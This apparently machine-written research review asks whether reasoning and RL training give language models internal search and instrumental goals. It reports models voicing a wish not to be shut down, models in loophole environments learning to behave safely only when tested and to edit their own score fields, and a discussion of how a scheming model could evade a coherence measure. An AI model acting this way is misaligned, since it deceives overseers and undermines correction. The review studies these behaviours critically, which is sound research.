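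They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. The researchers wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook's move when it chooses the sacrifice. They found three kinds of evidence that it does:

- They patched the square where the third move would land, using activations from a slightly altered board. On average this reduced the odds of the right first move as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most important of the unrelated squares had an effect equivalent to a fall to about 37%.
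- One component carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the researchers trained it on a network with random weights.

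The network also seems to compute the consequences of the third move. Some of its components link squares according to the legal moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. When the researchers blocked the relevant components from using information from the third move's square, the correct first move became much less likely in 60% of puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it considers more than one line and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Both abilities vary a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

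This version of Leela's network learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run. In Millidge's terms, it is an amortized system, yet part of what it learned was to look ahead.

There is a fuller explanation of the Sokoban network, in which Bush and colleagues had found plans that influenced its play. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. It stores them in sets of activations that work like maps of the board. A high value at a square on one map means that a box there will go right, for example, and other maps cover the other directions. The network fills them in as follows:

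1. It marks possible first steps next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks into paths, one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
4. When two paths compete at the same square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

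When the researchers erased what the 59 maps had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to 37 other sets of activations lowered it by about 10%. In a level with two equally good routes, they also cut the connections through which competing paths suppress each other, and both routes then stayed active.

The network comes very close to meeting all three conditions for search. It generates several paths, checks whether they connect a box to a target, and uses the result to choose among them. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for a learned system that is itself an optimizer.

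The network's objective also differs slightly from its reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the values on the maps do not depend on a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path because shorter paths connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. The difference is harmless here, but it shows that a system can search for something that isn't exactly what its training rewarded.

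The Sokoban network has an advantage over an ordinary language model, because it runs the same layers three times before each move and keeps its plan for the next one. Even without such a loop, a single pass can look some way ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network of $k$ layers, built on the same general design as language models, that searches a graph with a look-ahead of

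$$1 + 2^{\,k-3}$$

steps, or 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. The paper also proves that training on suitable worked examples can produce this network.

A search whose length depends on what it finds is harder to carry out in a single pass. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that this kind of search has to take place in the reasoning trace. On this view, a reasoning model could look a fixed distance ahead within each pass and use the trace for more open-ended searches.

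### Planned rhymes in language models

The best-known case of planning inside a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers had the model complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Anthropic reports that they had expected it to write word by word without much forethought.

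Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The line normally ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

So the model had at least two candidates, and one of them shaped the words that led up to it. The experiment does not show how the model chose between them, because suppressing "rabbit" removes a candidate without changing how the model evaluates it. The experiment in which Chen and colleagues deleted branches from written traces has the same weakness.

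Not every model plans couplets this way. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Gemma also ended its line with "habit", but the features for that word did not affect the output until just before the model wrote it.

Nainani and colleagues count a model as planning if it represents a later word in advance and if suppressing that representation changes the words in between. By this definition, Gemma planned in 13 of 60 programming tasks and improvised in 11, and the other 36 were unclear. One task was to sort a list by the second item in each entry. Gemma wrote a comma partly because it was going to write the "1" that selects the second item, and without the features for "1" it closed the bracket instead.

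The version of Gemma without instruction training also planned, but it solved only 7 of those 13 tasks. Sometimes it planned towards the wrong word. In another task it had two competing plans, and it found the right formula once the researchers suppressed the wrong plan. The model could already plan, so instruction training seems to have improved its choice of plan.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) repeated the rhyme test on 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Patching in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme in 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in the other models, because they attended to the rhyming word in the first line when generating the rhyme.

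These numbers come from only five pairs of couplets, so the 63% is imprecise, but the contrast is still large. It shows that a probe can be misleading on its own, because Llama-3.1-70B held information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked how far ahead models plan and whether they represent alternatives. They trained small language models and measured the mutual information between summaries of the activations at different points. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity $A$ reduces uncertainty about another, $B$:

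$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

How far ahead the models planned depended on the task. When they continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the activations before the first new word contained much less information about later words, with the amount falling to about a fifth of its starting value ten words ahead. When they had to find a path through a graph, the early activations still contained information about later steps. In short paths, they contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first, possibly because the models were working backwards from the goal.

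Each graph had two correct paths and one that did not lead to the goal. When a standard model took one correct path, its early activations contained more information about the other correct path than about the wrong one: 7.6 times as much on short problems and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The models apparently computed more than one solution. But both solutions were equally good, so comparing them would not have improved the answer. The researchers also did not intervene to test whether the unused path affected the choice.

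### A tic-tac-toe player before and after reinforcement learning

None of these language models had learned to write long reasoning traces through reinforcement learning. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small models with the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero and tracked how their activations changed. They used tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can work out the best moves in each. The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion. Each model wrote a trace followed by a move, and was rewarded for using the right format, making a legal move and making a best move.

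The larger Qwen model improved most. It chose a best move in 8.0% of positions before training and 75.6% after, and it did almost as well on positions it had not trained on. All 16 of its games against one of the faster commercial models ended in draws. However, its accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers drew the board with characters instead of describing it in words.

Rotating or reflecting a board moves the best square but does not otherwise change the problem. When shown two versions of the same board, the trained model chose matching moves only 56.7% of the time if it had trained on that group of boards, and 57.7% if it had not. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model does not use symmetry.

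Ordinary mistakes explain part of this. In positions with a single best move, the model found it about 62% of the time. Two independent attempts at that rate would both succeed only 39% of the time, but the model's moves matched in about 60% of such pairs. Some of the extra agreement is probably because a position that is hard in one orientation is usually hard in the others. Still, a player that searched the whole game correctly would match every time on these boards.

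Nagar and Tan then used a sparse autoencoder to see which properties of a position dominated the activations in a middle layer. The table gives a measure of how cleanly each property separated the positions. This measure is most useful for comparing the same property before and after training. The table also gives probe scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Property | Separation before training | Separation after | Probe before | Probe after |
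|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Symmetry (a test on pairs of boards) | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training made the stage of the game much more prominent, but the probes found no more information about strategy or symmetry than before. Nagar and Tan also found only weak signs of forks, moves that create two threats at once. They conclude that the model got better at using information already in the prompt and did not learn more abstract ideas about the game.

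The traces support this to some extent. Some look like search but cannot be accurate records of one. In one trace, the model planned a move, the opponent's forced reply and a win, but it miscounted the pieces, and the "forced" reply was on an occupied square. The program still scored the model's move as optimal, because the player had only two legal moves and would lose after either one. In another trace, the model chose an optimal move after writing that the board had two O's and one empty square, when it had one O and six empty squares.

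However, Nagar and Tan read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its trace, so their readings would miss any fork that first appears during writing. They acknowledge this limit, which matters a great deal for reasoning models because the search is supposed to happen in the text.

Their intervention also complicates the conclusion. They took pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and patched the activations where the model gives its answer. With layer 25 of 28 patched, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the patch. Patching the middle layers they tested had no effect, so the features that training made more prominent there do not seem to determine the move by themselves. It is therefore still unclear what produced the large gain in accuracy.

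### Changing answers without words

Some models do their extra reasoning in activations instead of text, the kind of system Kokotajlo ranked as least safe. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied one with 3.5 billion parameters. It passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers trained it to answer after varying numbers of loops, so researchers can stop it after any loop and see which answer it would give.

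Cui and Ye gave the model 260 questions, each with four possible answers, and followed it for 30 loops. When asked what starfish are, it first favoured "fish" and then changed to the correct answer, "echinoderm". The model backtracked in 32% of cases, which they defined as favouring one answer for at least three loops and later settling on another. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

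The model was right in 52% of the cases where it backtracked, an accuracy 34% higher than when it did not. If that is a relative difference, it was right about 39% of the time without backtracking. Cui and Ye infer that backtracking made the model more accurate. But the two groups of cases differ in other ways, so it would be better to compare the model's answers before and after it backtracked in the same cases.

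The model also settled sooner when the wrong options were replaced with implausible ones. The paper's summary gives the reduction in exploration as 54%, but in the detailed results the original questions took 54% more loops than these easier versions, which would make exploration on the easier versions about 35% shorter. Either way, the model used more computation when the options were harder to tell apart.

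Cui and Ye call this search, but it meets little of the three-part test. The question supplied all four candidates, so the model did not have to generate any. The experiment does not show the model working out the consequences of an answer, and answers to factual questions hardly have any. Cui and Ye also did not alter the model's assessment of an option to see whether its choice changed.

A simpler explanation is that the model gathers evidence gradually, starting with superficial associations. Someone taking a quiz may lean towards "fish" because of the word "starfish" and then remember a biology lesson, without searching for anything. The even spread of probability at the start, which Cui and Ye call exploration, could just mean that the model has done little processing by then.

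The experiment does show that a model can change its answer without writing anything, which is another reason not to conclude much from a narrow trace.

### Whether training teaches the steps or their timing

Studies of repeated attempts suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a small model more often give right answers it could already give. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the same pattern in activations. They used sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 types by their role in the reasoning. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's activations that pushes the model towards writing that type of sentence.

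They then built a hybrid. The base model wrote the answer, and the reasoning model ran alongside it. When the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which type of step was due, and the program pushed the base model in that direction. The measure of success was how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

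For example, on a set of school mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, the reasoning model 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered 94% of the gap between the other two. Across four models trained with reinforcement learning, the average recovery on three mathematics tests was about 76%, and the program pushed only 5 to 12% of tokens. When the program picked the type of step at random, recovery fell to between 20 and 28%.

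Recovery averaged only 11% for models trained to imitate R1's traces. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation can teach new ones. They acknowledge that recovery may instead be low because their method works less well on these models.

This fits the experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which replacing 4% of a base model's tokens recovered most of the improvement. It also leaves the same question open, because Venhoff and colleagues describe the decisions about timing as heuristics but did not test whether the reasoning model makes them by comparing where different steps would lead.

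They also limited answers to 2,048 tokens. R1 used several times as many on hard competition problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about the long traces in which search would matter most.

### How far results from small models carry over

Positive findings in small networks are better evidence about larger ones than negative findings are. The Sokoban network shows that reinforcement learning can produce a planner without anyone designing one, so it is reasonable to take the possibility seriously in larger systems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model represents forks only weakly, but that is very little evidence about a model hundreds of times its size.

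Factors other than size also matter. Gemma-3-27B used a planned rhyme at the line break, but the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did not. Results from one model family may therefore not hold for another, even at a similar scale.

Long traces are difficult to study in this way. In chess or a couplet, researchers know which future move or word to look for, and the relevant computation takes one pass or a few. A reasoning model may run tens of thousands of passes on one problem, and its plan could be an approach to a proof, which is much harder to label than a square or a rhyme. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers still have little mechanistic insight into why long traces help. This work also requires access to a model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most of the strongest models.

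The most useful next experiment, which none of these studies has done, would be on a large reasoning model with public weights. Researchers would find the activations that represent how promising the current approach looks, reverse that assessment halfway through a trace, and see whether the model switches to a different approach.

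## Experiments on goal pursuit that vary reasoning length or training stage

A model can search well without pursuing goals of its own. To test whether more reasoning makes a model more consequentialist, researchers can change one factor and watch for instrumental behaviour. They can have the same model reason for longer about the same questions, or give the same questions to checkpoints from different stages of training. Researchers also often compare a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning model, but the results are harder to interpret because the two usually differ in other ways.

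If the pessimists are right, longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning should both increase instrumental behaviour, even in settings that have little to do with the training.

### Longer reasoning and questions about shutdown

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. They controlled the length mainly through the prompt, where they gave Claude and open-weight models a budget of up to 16,384 reasoning tokens, told them to use all of it, and added a phrase such as "think harder". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. Models wrote more when the budget was larger, though not in proportion.

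They also let the models choose the length of their answers, sampled five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

Some of the tasks were trivial questions with added distractors. For example, a prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, mention some irrelevant probabilities, and ask how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as the reasoning grew longer. With five distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, while o3's accuracy changed little.

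When the question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, models often named the puzzle and applied its complicated solution, although the answer was "1". In these cases, they used the extra reasoning to carry out a learned heuristic on the wrong problem.

The two ways of varying length can also give opposite results. On logic puzzles with many clues, all nine models were less accurate when they spontaneously wrote longer answers. But several, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, became more accurate when the prompt gave them a larger budget. A model may write a longer answer because it has difficulty with the puzzle, so the extra length doesn't necessarily cause the lower accuracy.

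Gema and colleagues then gave the models 15 sets of questions about behaviour relevant to AI risk. One set, with 953 questions, concerned self-preservation. A typical question told the model that its developers had built a better assistant and decided to unplug it, and asked whether it was okay with that. The researchers counted the answers that expressed no wish to survive:

| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
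|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| o3 | 72% | 76% |
| R1 | 71–72% | 71–72% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 moved consistently towards self-preservation. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini moved away from it. On the question sets about gaining power and wealth, the trends were mostly flat or too noisy to interpret. If longer reasoning generally led models to discover instrumental strategies, it should have affected more than one model and more than one set of questions.

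Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning also doesn't look much like a search for ways to reach a goal. In one published trace, it noted that a better assistant would produce the better outcome, which is an argument for accepting shutdown. Despite this argument, it described a "subtle reluctance about potential termination" and answered that it was not okay with being unplugged, because this seemed the more honest account of its inner state.

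The questions are about the model's feelings, and the prompt requires it to keep reasoning when there is little to work out, so it is unsurprising that some models introspect. Other traces included the statement that shutdown would stop the model from helping people, which is closer to an instrumental reason, but often with the caveat that the model's apparent preference might only be a simulated response.

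### Whether longer reasoning makes errors more consistent

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether steady pursuit of the wrong goal or confusion becomes a more common cause of failure as models reason for longer. They told the two apart by consistency, because a system pursuing the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake every time, while a confused system's mistakes should vary between attempts.

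They ran each model about 30 times or more on the same question and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much the individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

To apply this to a question with four options, we can write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the first option is correct, the target is $(1,0,0,0)$. A model that always picks the second option gives $(0,1,0,0)$. Its error is the squared distance from the target, $1+1=2$, and its error-incoherence is 0 because its answers never vary.

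Now suppose a model never picks the right option but spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong ones. Each answer still has an error of 2. The average answer is $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, so

$$\text{bias}^2 = 1 + 3\left(\tfrac13\right)^2 = \tfrac43, \qquad \text{variance} = \left(\tfrac23\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac13\right)^2 = \tfrac23$$

and the error-incoherence is $\tfrac23 \div 2 = \tfrac13$. These two models are wrong equally often, but one of them is wrong in a more consistent way.

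Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge exams, programming tasks, and some of the AI-risk questions that Gema and colleagues used. For the exams, they mostly used a related measure based on probabilities, and report that squared error gave similar results. On every task, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

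This could be partly because models write more about hard questions. To control for this, the researchers split the answers to each question by length into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer answers were still more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger reasoning budgets had the opposite effect, making errors slightly less incoherent in every model tested this way except Claude Sonnet 4. Changing the budget is the better test of what more reasoning does, because the researchers set the budget, while the model itself determined the spontaneous variation in length. The main finding is therefore mostly about when models happen to reason for a long time, and it gives little reason to think that asking a model to reason more makes its errors less consistent.

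*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result of the comparison between halves. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument could make several plausible. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. The experiment can't rule this out.

RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure is a ratio, so a model with very small errors can score as highly incoherent. That score isn't reassuring if the model is otherwise extremely capable. In the comments, members of the paper's team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their claims about future AI went too far. They revised their blog post but defended the measure, arguing that a deceptive model with a hidden goal would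 consistently reach the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias.

That defence works only if the model acts on its hidden goal nearly every time. Suppose a model picks the right option most of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, with probability $p$. Then

$$\text{error} = 2p, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = 2p^2, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = 1 - p$$

A model that makes the same error in 10% of cases, and no other errors, has an error-incoherence of 0.9. A scheming model that misbehaved only occasionally, always for the same purpose, would also get a high score, which could be mistaken for a sign of random confusion.

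This does not explain why the score rose with longer reasoning. Models are wrong more often on the questions they reason about longest, and under this formula more errors would lower the score. But the formula does mean that a model with a high score could still have a stable hidden aim.

A model can also pursue the same goal while behaving inconsistently, like a burglar who tries the door one night and the window the next. Exam questions don't offer a model such a choice of routes, and they give it little reason to pursue anything except the right answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in the revised post that they need tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also argues that the single score combines failures with different causes.

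In an experiment closer to the subject of goals, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their average end point approached the right target faster than their individual runs became consistent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were aiming somewhere else. That seems right, so "bias" in this experiment is not a good model of a misaligned goal.

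The results on shutdown questions are the most useful for the debate over goals. Hägele and colleagues published a case where Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently nearly every time they asked it. If this is typical, the model's fall from 60% to 47% in the earlier experiment reflects a change in its mix of answers, and longer reasoning probably did not uncover a settled wish to survive.

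### Instrumental answers during training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tracked instrumental answers in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model whose developers released versions from many points in training.

The model's developers first trained it to imitate worked examples, then tuned it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then applied RLVR. Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses that scored at least 0.5 as instrumental.

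| Version | Instrumental responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation training | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference tuning | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose and then fell, but there is little evidence that RLVR caused the rise. Most of it came during preference tuning, before RLVR began. The rate peaked at step 200, but it was much lower in the versions just before and after, and a single prompt changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so the peak could easily be due to chance. The fall is much clearer. Between the end of preference tuning and the final version, the number of instrumental responses dropped from 29 to 9. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion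 parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation training to 22.4% at the end.

Taken at face value, this result contradicts the prediction that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes instrumental behaviour more common elsewhere. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such training rewards correct answers to narrow problems and does little to encourage gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. They warn against treating the result as evidence that models trained this way are safe.

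The measurement also has problems. Alparslan and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by having a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same responses. The two models agreed on 69% of labels on average, from 55% at step 200 to 88% for the final version. The researchers think this supports the direction of the change, though not necessarily the exact rates.

The detailed figures, however, suggest that Gemini gave nearly every response a score close to zero. For the first version, the final version and several in between, the share of labels on which the judges agreed is exactly the share that GPT-4o labelled as not instrumental, as would happen if Gemini had labelled no responses as instrumental. The average difference between the two judges' scores for the first version, 0.303, is also the same as GPT-4o's average score. If Gemini did score this way, agreement increased towards the end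 only because GPT-4o was finding fewer instrumental responses, and the whole trend depends on GPT-4o.

The limit on response length could also explain some or all of the fall. The researchers stopped every response at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If OLMo's traces grew during training, as R1-Zero's did, more of the later responses would have ended before the model had settled on a plan, so the judge would have had less to object to.

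Finally, the prompts only ask models to describe plans, so the experiment is better evidence about how training changes what models write than about what they would do. One prompt asks for a plan for a climate conference that some influential sceptics will attend, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. A model that includes such steps may just be following the instructions, and one that leaves them out might still take them if it had the tools.

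The outcome may depend on what the training rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) used reinforcement learning in four environments with deliberate loopholes. A model could earn more reward by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test, by overstating its confidence in its answers, by copying text to raise an automatic score, or by changing a score field it could access.

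Models often learned to use these loopholes without being told to. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or even improved, so a developer who watched only that measure could have missed the problem. The exploits carried over to other settings to a limited extent. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned by imitating another model.

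Changing a score field is a simple instrumental behaviour, and here training clearly increased it. But the model may have found the exploit by chance, and training may then have reinforced it into a habit. Limited transfer fits a collection of such habits better than a general desire for reward, which should have led models to look for loopholes in every task.

### Cooperation in economic games

Economic games offer choices with clear consequences. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to keep some money or put it into a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally. If there are four players and the pot doubles, someone who contributes $100 gets only $50 of it back, so each player earns more by keeping the money. But if all four contribute everything they have, they each double their money.

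In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had pairs of models play this game and others, running each game 100 times. The table also includes the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game |
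|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, sometimes much less. The change was smallest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where both versions are the same model with reasoning switched on or off. The models in the other pairs were trained differently, so reasoning is not the only possible cause of the difference.

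Li and Shirado also varied the reasoning of one model, GPT-4o, by dividing its decision into steps. It cooperated 96% of the time with one step and 33% with 15. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one published set ended with an instruction to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows that instruction will probably become more selfish, however well it reasons.

More selfish choices did not always earn more points. Four copies of o1 averaged 740 points over ten rounds together, compared with 3,932 for four copies of GPT-4o. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by taking advantage of their contributions. The prompt didn't say how many rounds there would be, only that future interactions were uncertain. So o1 worked out the immediate payoffs but did not find the strategy that would have earned it more over time. This resembles the shallow planning that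 other researchers found in four-in-a-row.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a longer public goods game. In each round, players could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview. The results for o3-mini complicate this comparison because the researchers tested the same model at three effort settings:

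| o3-mini effort | Average contribution (of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 |

More effort led to larger contributions, which is the opposite of what the comparison between models suggests. But contributions at high effort varied widely, so this trend is uncertain. More effort also led to lower earnings, and at high effort the players earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. This is probably because they punished one another more, since a punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. The prompts did not tell the models what to aim for, so low earnings don't show that they failed at their own goal, but extra reasoning evidently did not make them better at maximising tokens.

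The contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning players has largely disappeared in newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas with or without reasoning. They cooperated when the researchers changed the rules, especially when players could sign contracts that moved payments between them or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. The models mostly justified their choices at least partly by their own payoffs. Pursuing their own payoff can explain both the defection and the cooperation, since defecting earns more in the plain game and cooperating can earn more with a contract.

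*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) provides the most direct test of reasoning effort. It studies whether models cooperate more with players they believe are similar to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini showed much the same pattern at four effort settings, the lowest of which had no reasoning. With more reasoning, it switched more sharply between defecting and cooperating. Longer reasoning seems to have made it apply the same rule more precisely.

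These games therefore don't establish that reasoning makes models selfish. The standard analysis of a one-off dilemma assumes that players maximise their own payoff, and models are trained on plenty of game theory. A model may defect without wanting money, because it treats the game as an exercise that calls for this analysis, as a student would in an economics exam.

### Honesty when it has a cost

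In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made models less willing to deceive when deception was advantageous, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning generally pushed models towards self-interest. They asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000.

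Models either answered at once or first wrote 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. When they answered at once, they favoured honesty in about 80% of cases, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. They were more honest when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally made them more honest still. Most of the models were open-weight and had no special reasoning training, but Gemini 3 Flash, which has it, was also more honest after reasoning.

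Yuan and colleagues doubt that the models were finding good arguments for honesty. They removed the end of each reasoning trace, where the model revealed its decision, and had Gemini 3 Flash predict the decision from the rest. It was correct for about 97% of the traces that led to honesty but only about 53% of those that led to deception, which Yuan and colleagues describe as no better than chance.

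That description undersells the traces. Half of the traces in the test led to each outcome, and Gemini wrongly predicted deception for only about 3% of the honest ones. When it did predict deception, it was therefore right about

$$\frac{53}{53+3} \approx 95\%$$

of the time. Around half of the deceptive decisions left clear signs in the text. The other half followed traces that looked like the ones leading to honesty, often balanced lists of pros and cons. In those cases, the written evaluation didn't visibly determine the choice, which counts against describing it as search.

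Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers are more stable states of the network, and that reasoning moves a model away from less stable ones. They show that rewording the question, sampling again, or adding noise to the activations reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. Part of this difference would appear anyway if the model usually answers honestly. If a model is honest in 70% of its attempts at a dilemma, a new attempt will reverse a deceptive answer 70% of the time but an honest one only 30% of the time. The reversals alone are therefore weak support for the explanation, though the researchers also have other evidence, including a direct comparison of activations.

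Whatever the mechanism, reasoning did not lead these models to the profitable lie. The stakes were imaginary and belonged to the user, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave if it would lose something by being honest, such as the chance to succeed at its task.

### The results by amount, scope and objective

The three quantities in the earlier formula, namely how much a system searches, how widely, and for what, help to separate these results.

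| Experiment | Amount of search | Scope of search | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown questions, longer reasoning | More text, but not clearly more search | Not tested | One model expressed more wish to survive, and two expressed less |
| Consistency of errors, longer reasoning | Not measured directly | Not tested | No sign of a stable wrong aim, but the measure could miss one |
| OLMo-3, later in RLVR | Not measured | Fewer written plans that go beyond the task, according to one judge | Unclear |
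| Rewards with loopholes | Not measured | Models changed their own scores or gamed the test | Reward-seeking or learned habits |
| Cooperation games | Enough to work out immediate payoffs | Fixed by the rules | Usually the player's own payoff |
| Honesty dilemmas, longer reasoning | Choices changed, often without a visible argument | Fixed by the two options | More weight on honesty |

The evidence on the objective is the most informative, because longer reasoning shifts behaviour in different directions. Longer reasoning may make a model pursue more thoroughly whatever aim the prompt and its training suggest. That aim is often to collect points in a game with payoffs, and usually to tell the truth in a dilemma about a colleague's work. This explanation fits the results better than a general drive towards self-preservation or gain, which should have moved most models the same way in most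 settings. It would mean that longer reasoning makes a model more consequentialist in some tasks without giving it a single goal across tasks.

These experiments provide the least evidence about scope. Nearly all of them offered a fixed set of answers or asked for a description, so a model that thought of a strategy outside the task could not have carried it out. The exceptions are the environments with loopholes, where models did learn to step outside the intended task when training rewarded it. The absence of such behaviour in the other experiments is weak evidence about what a model would do if it had tools, a long task and an obstacle in its way.

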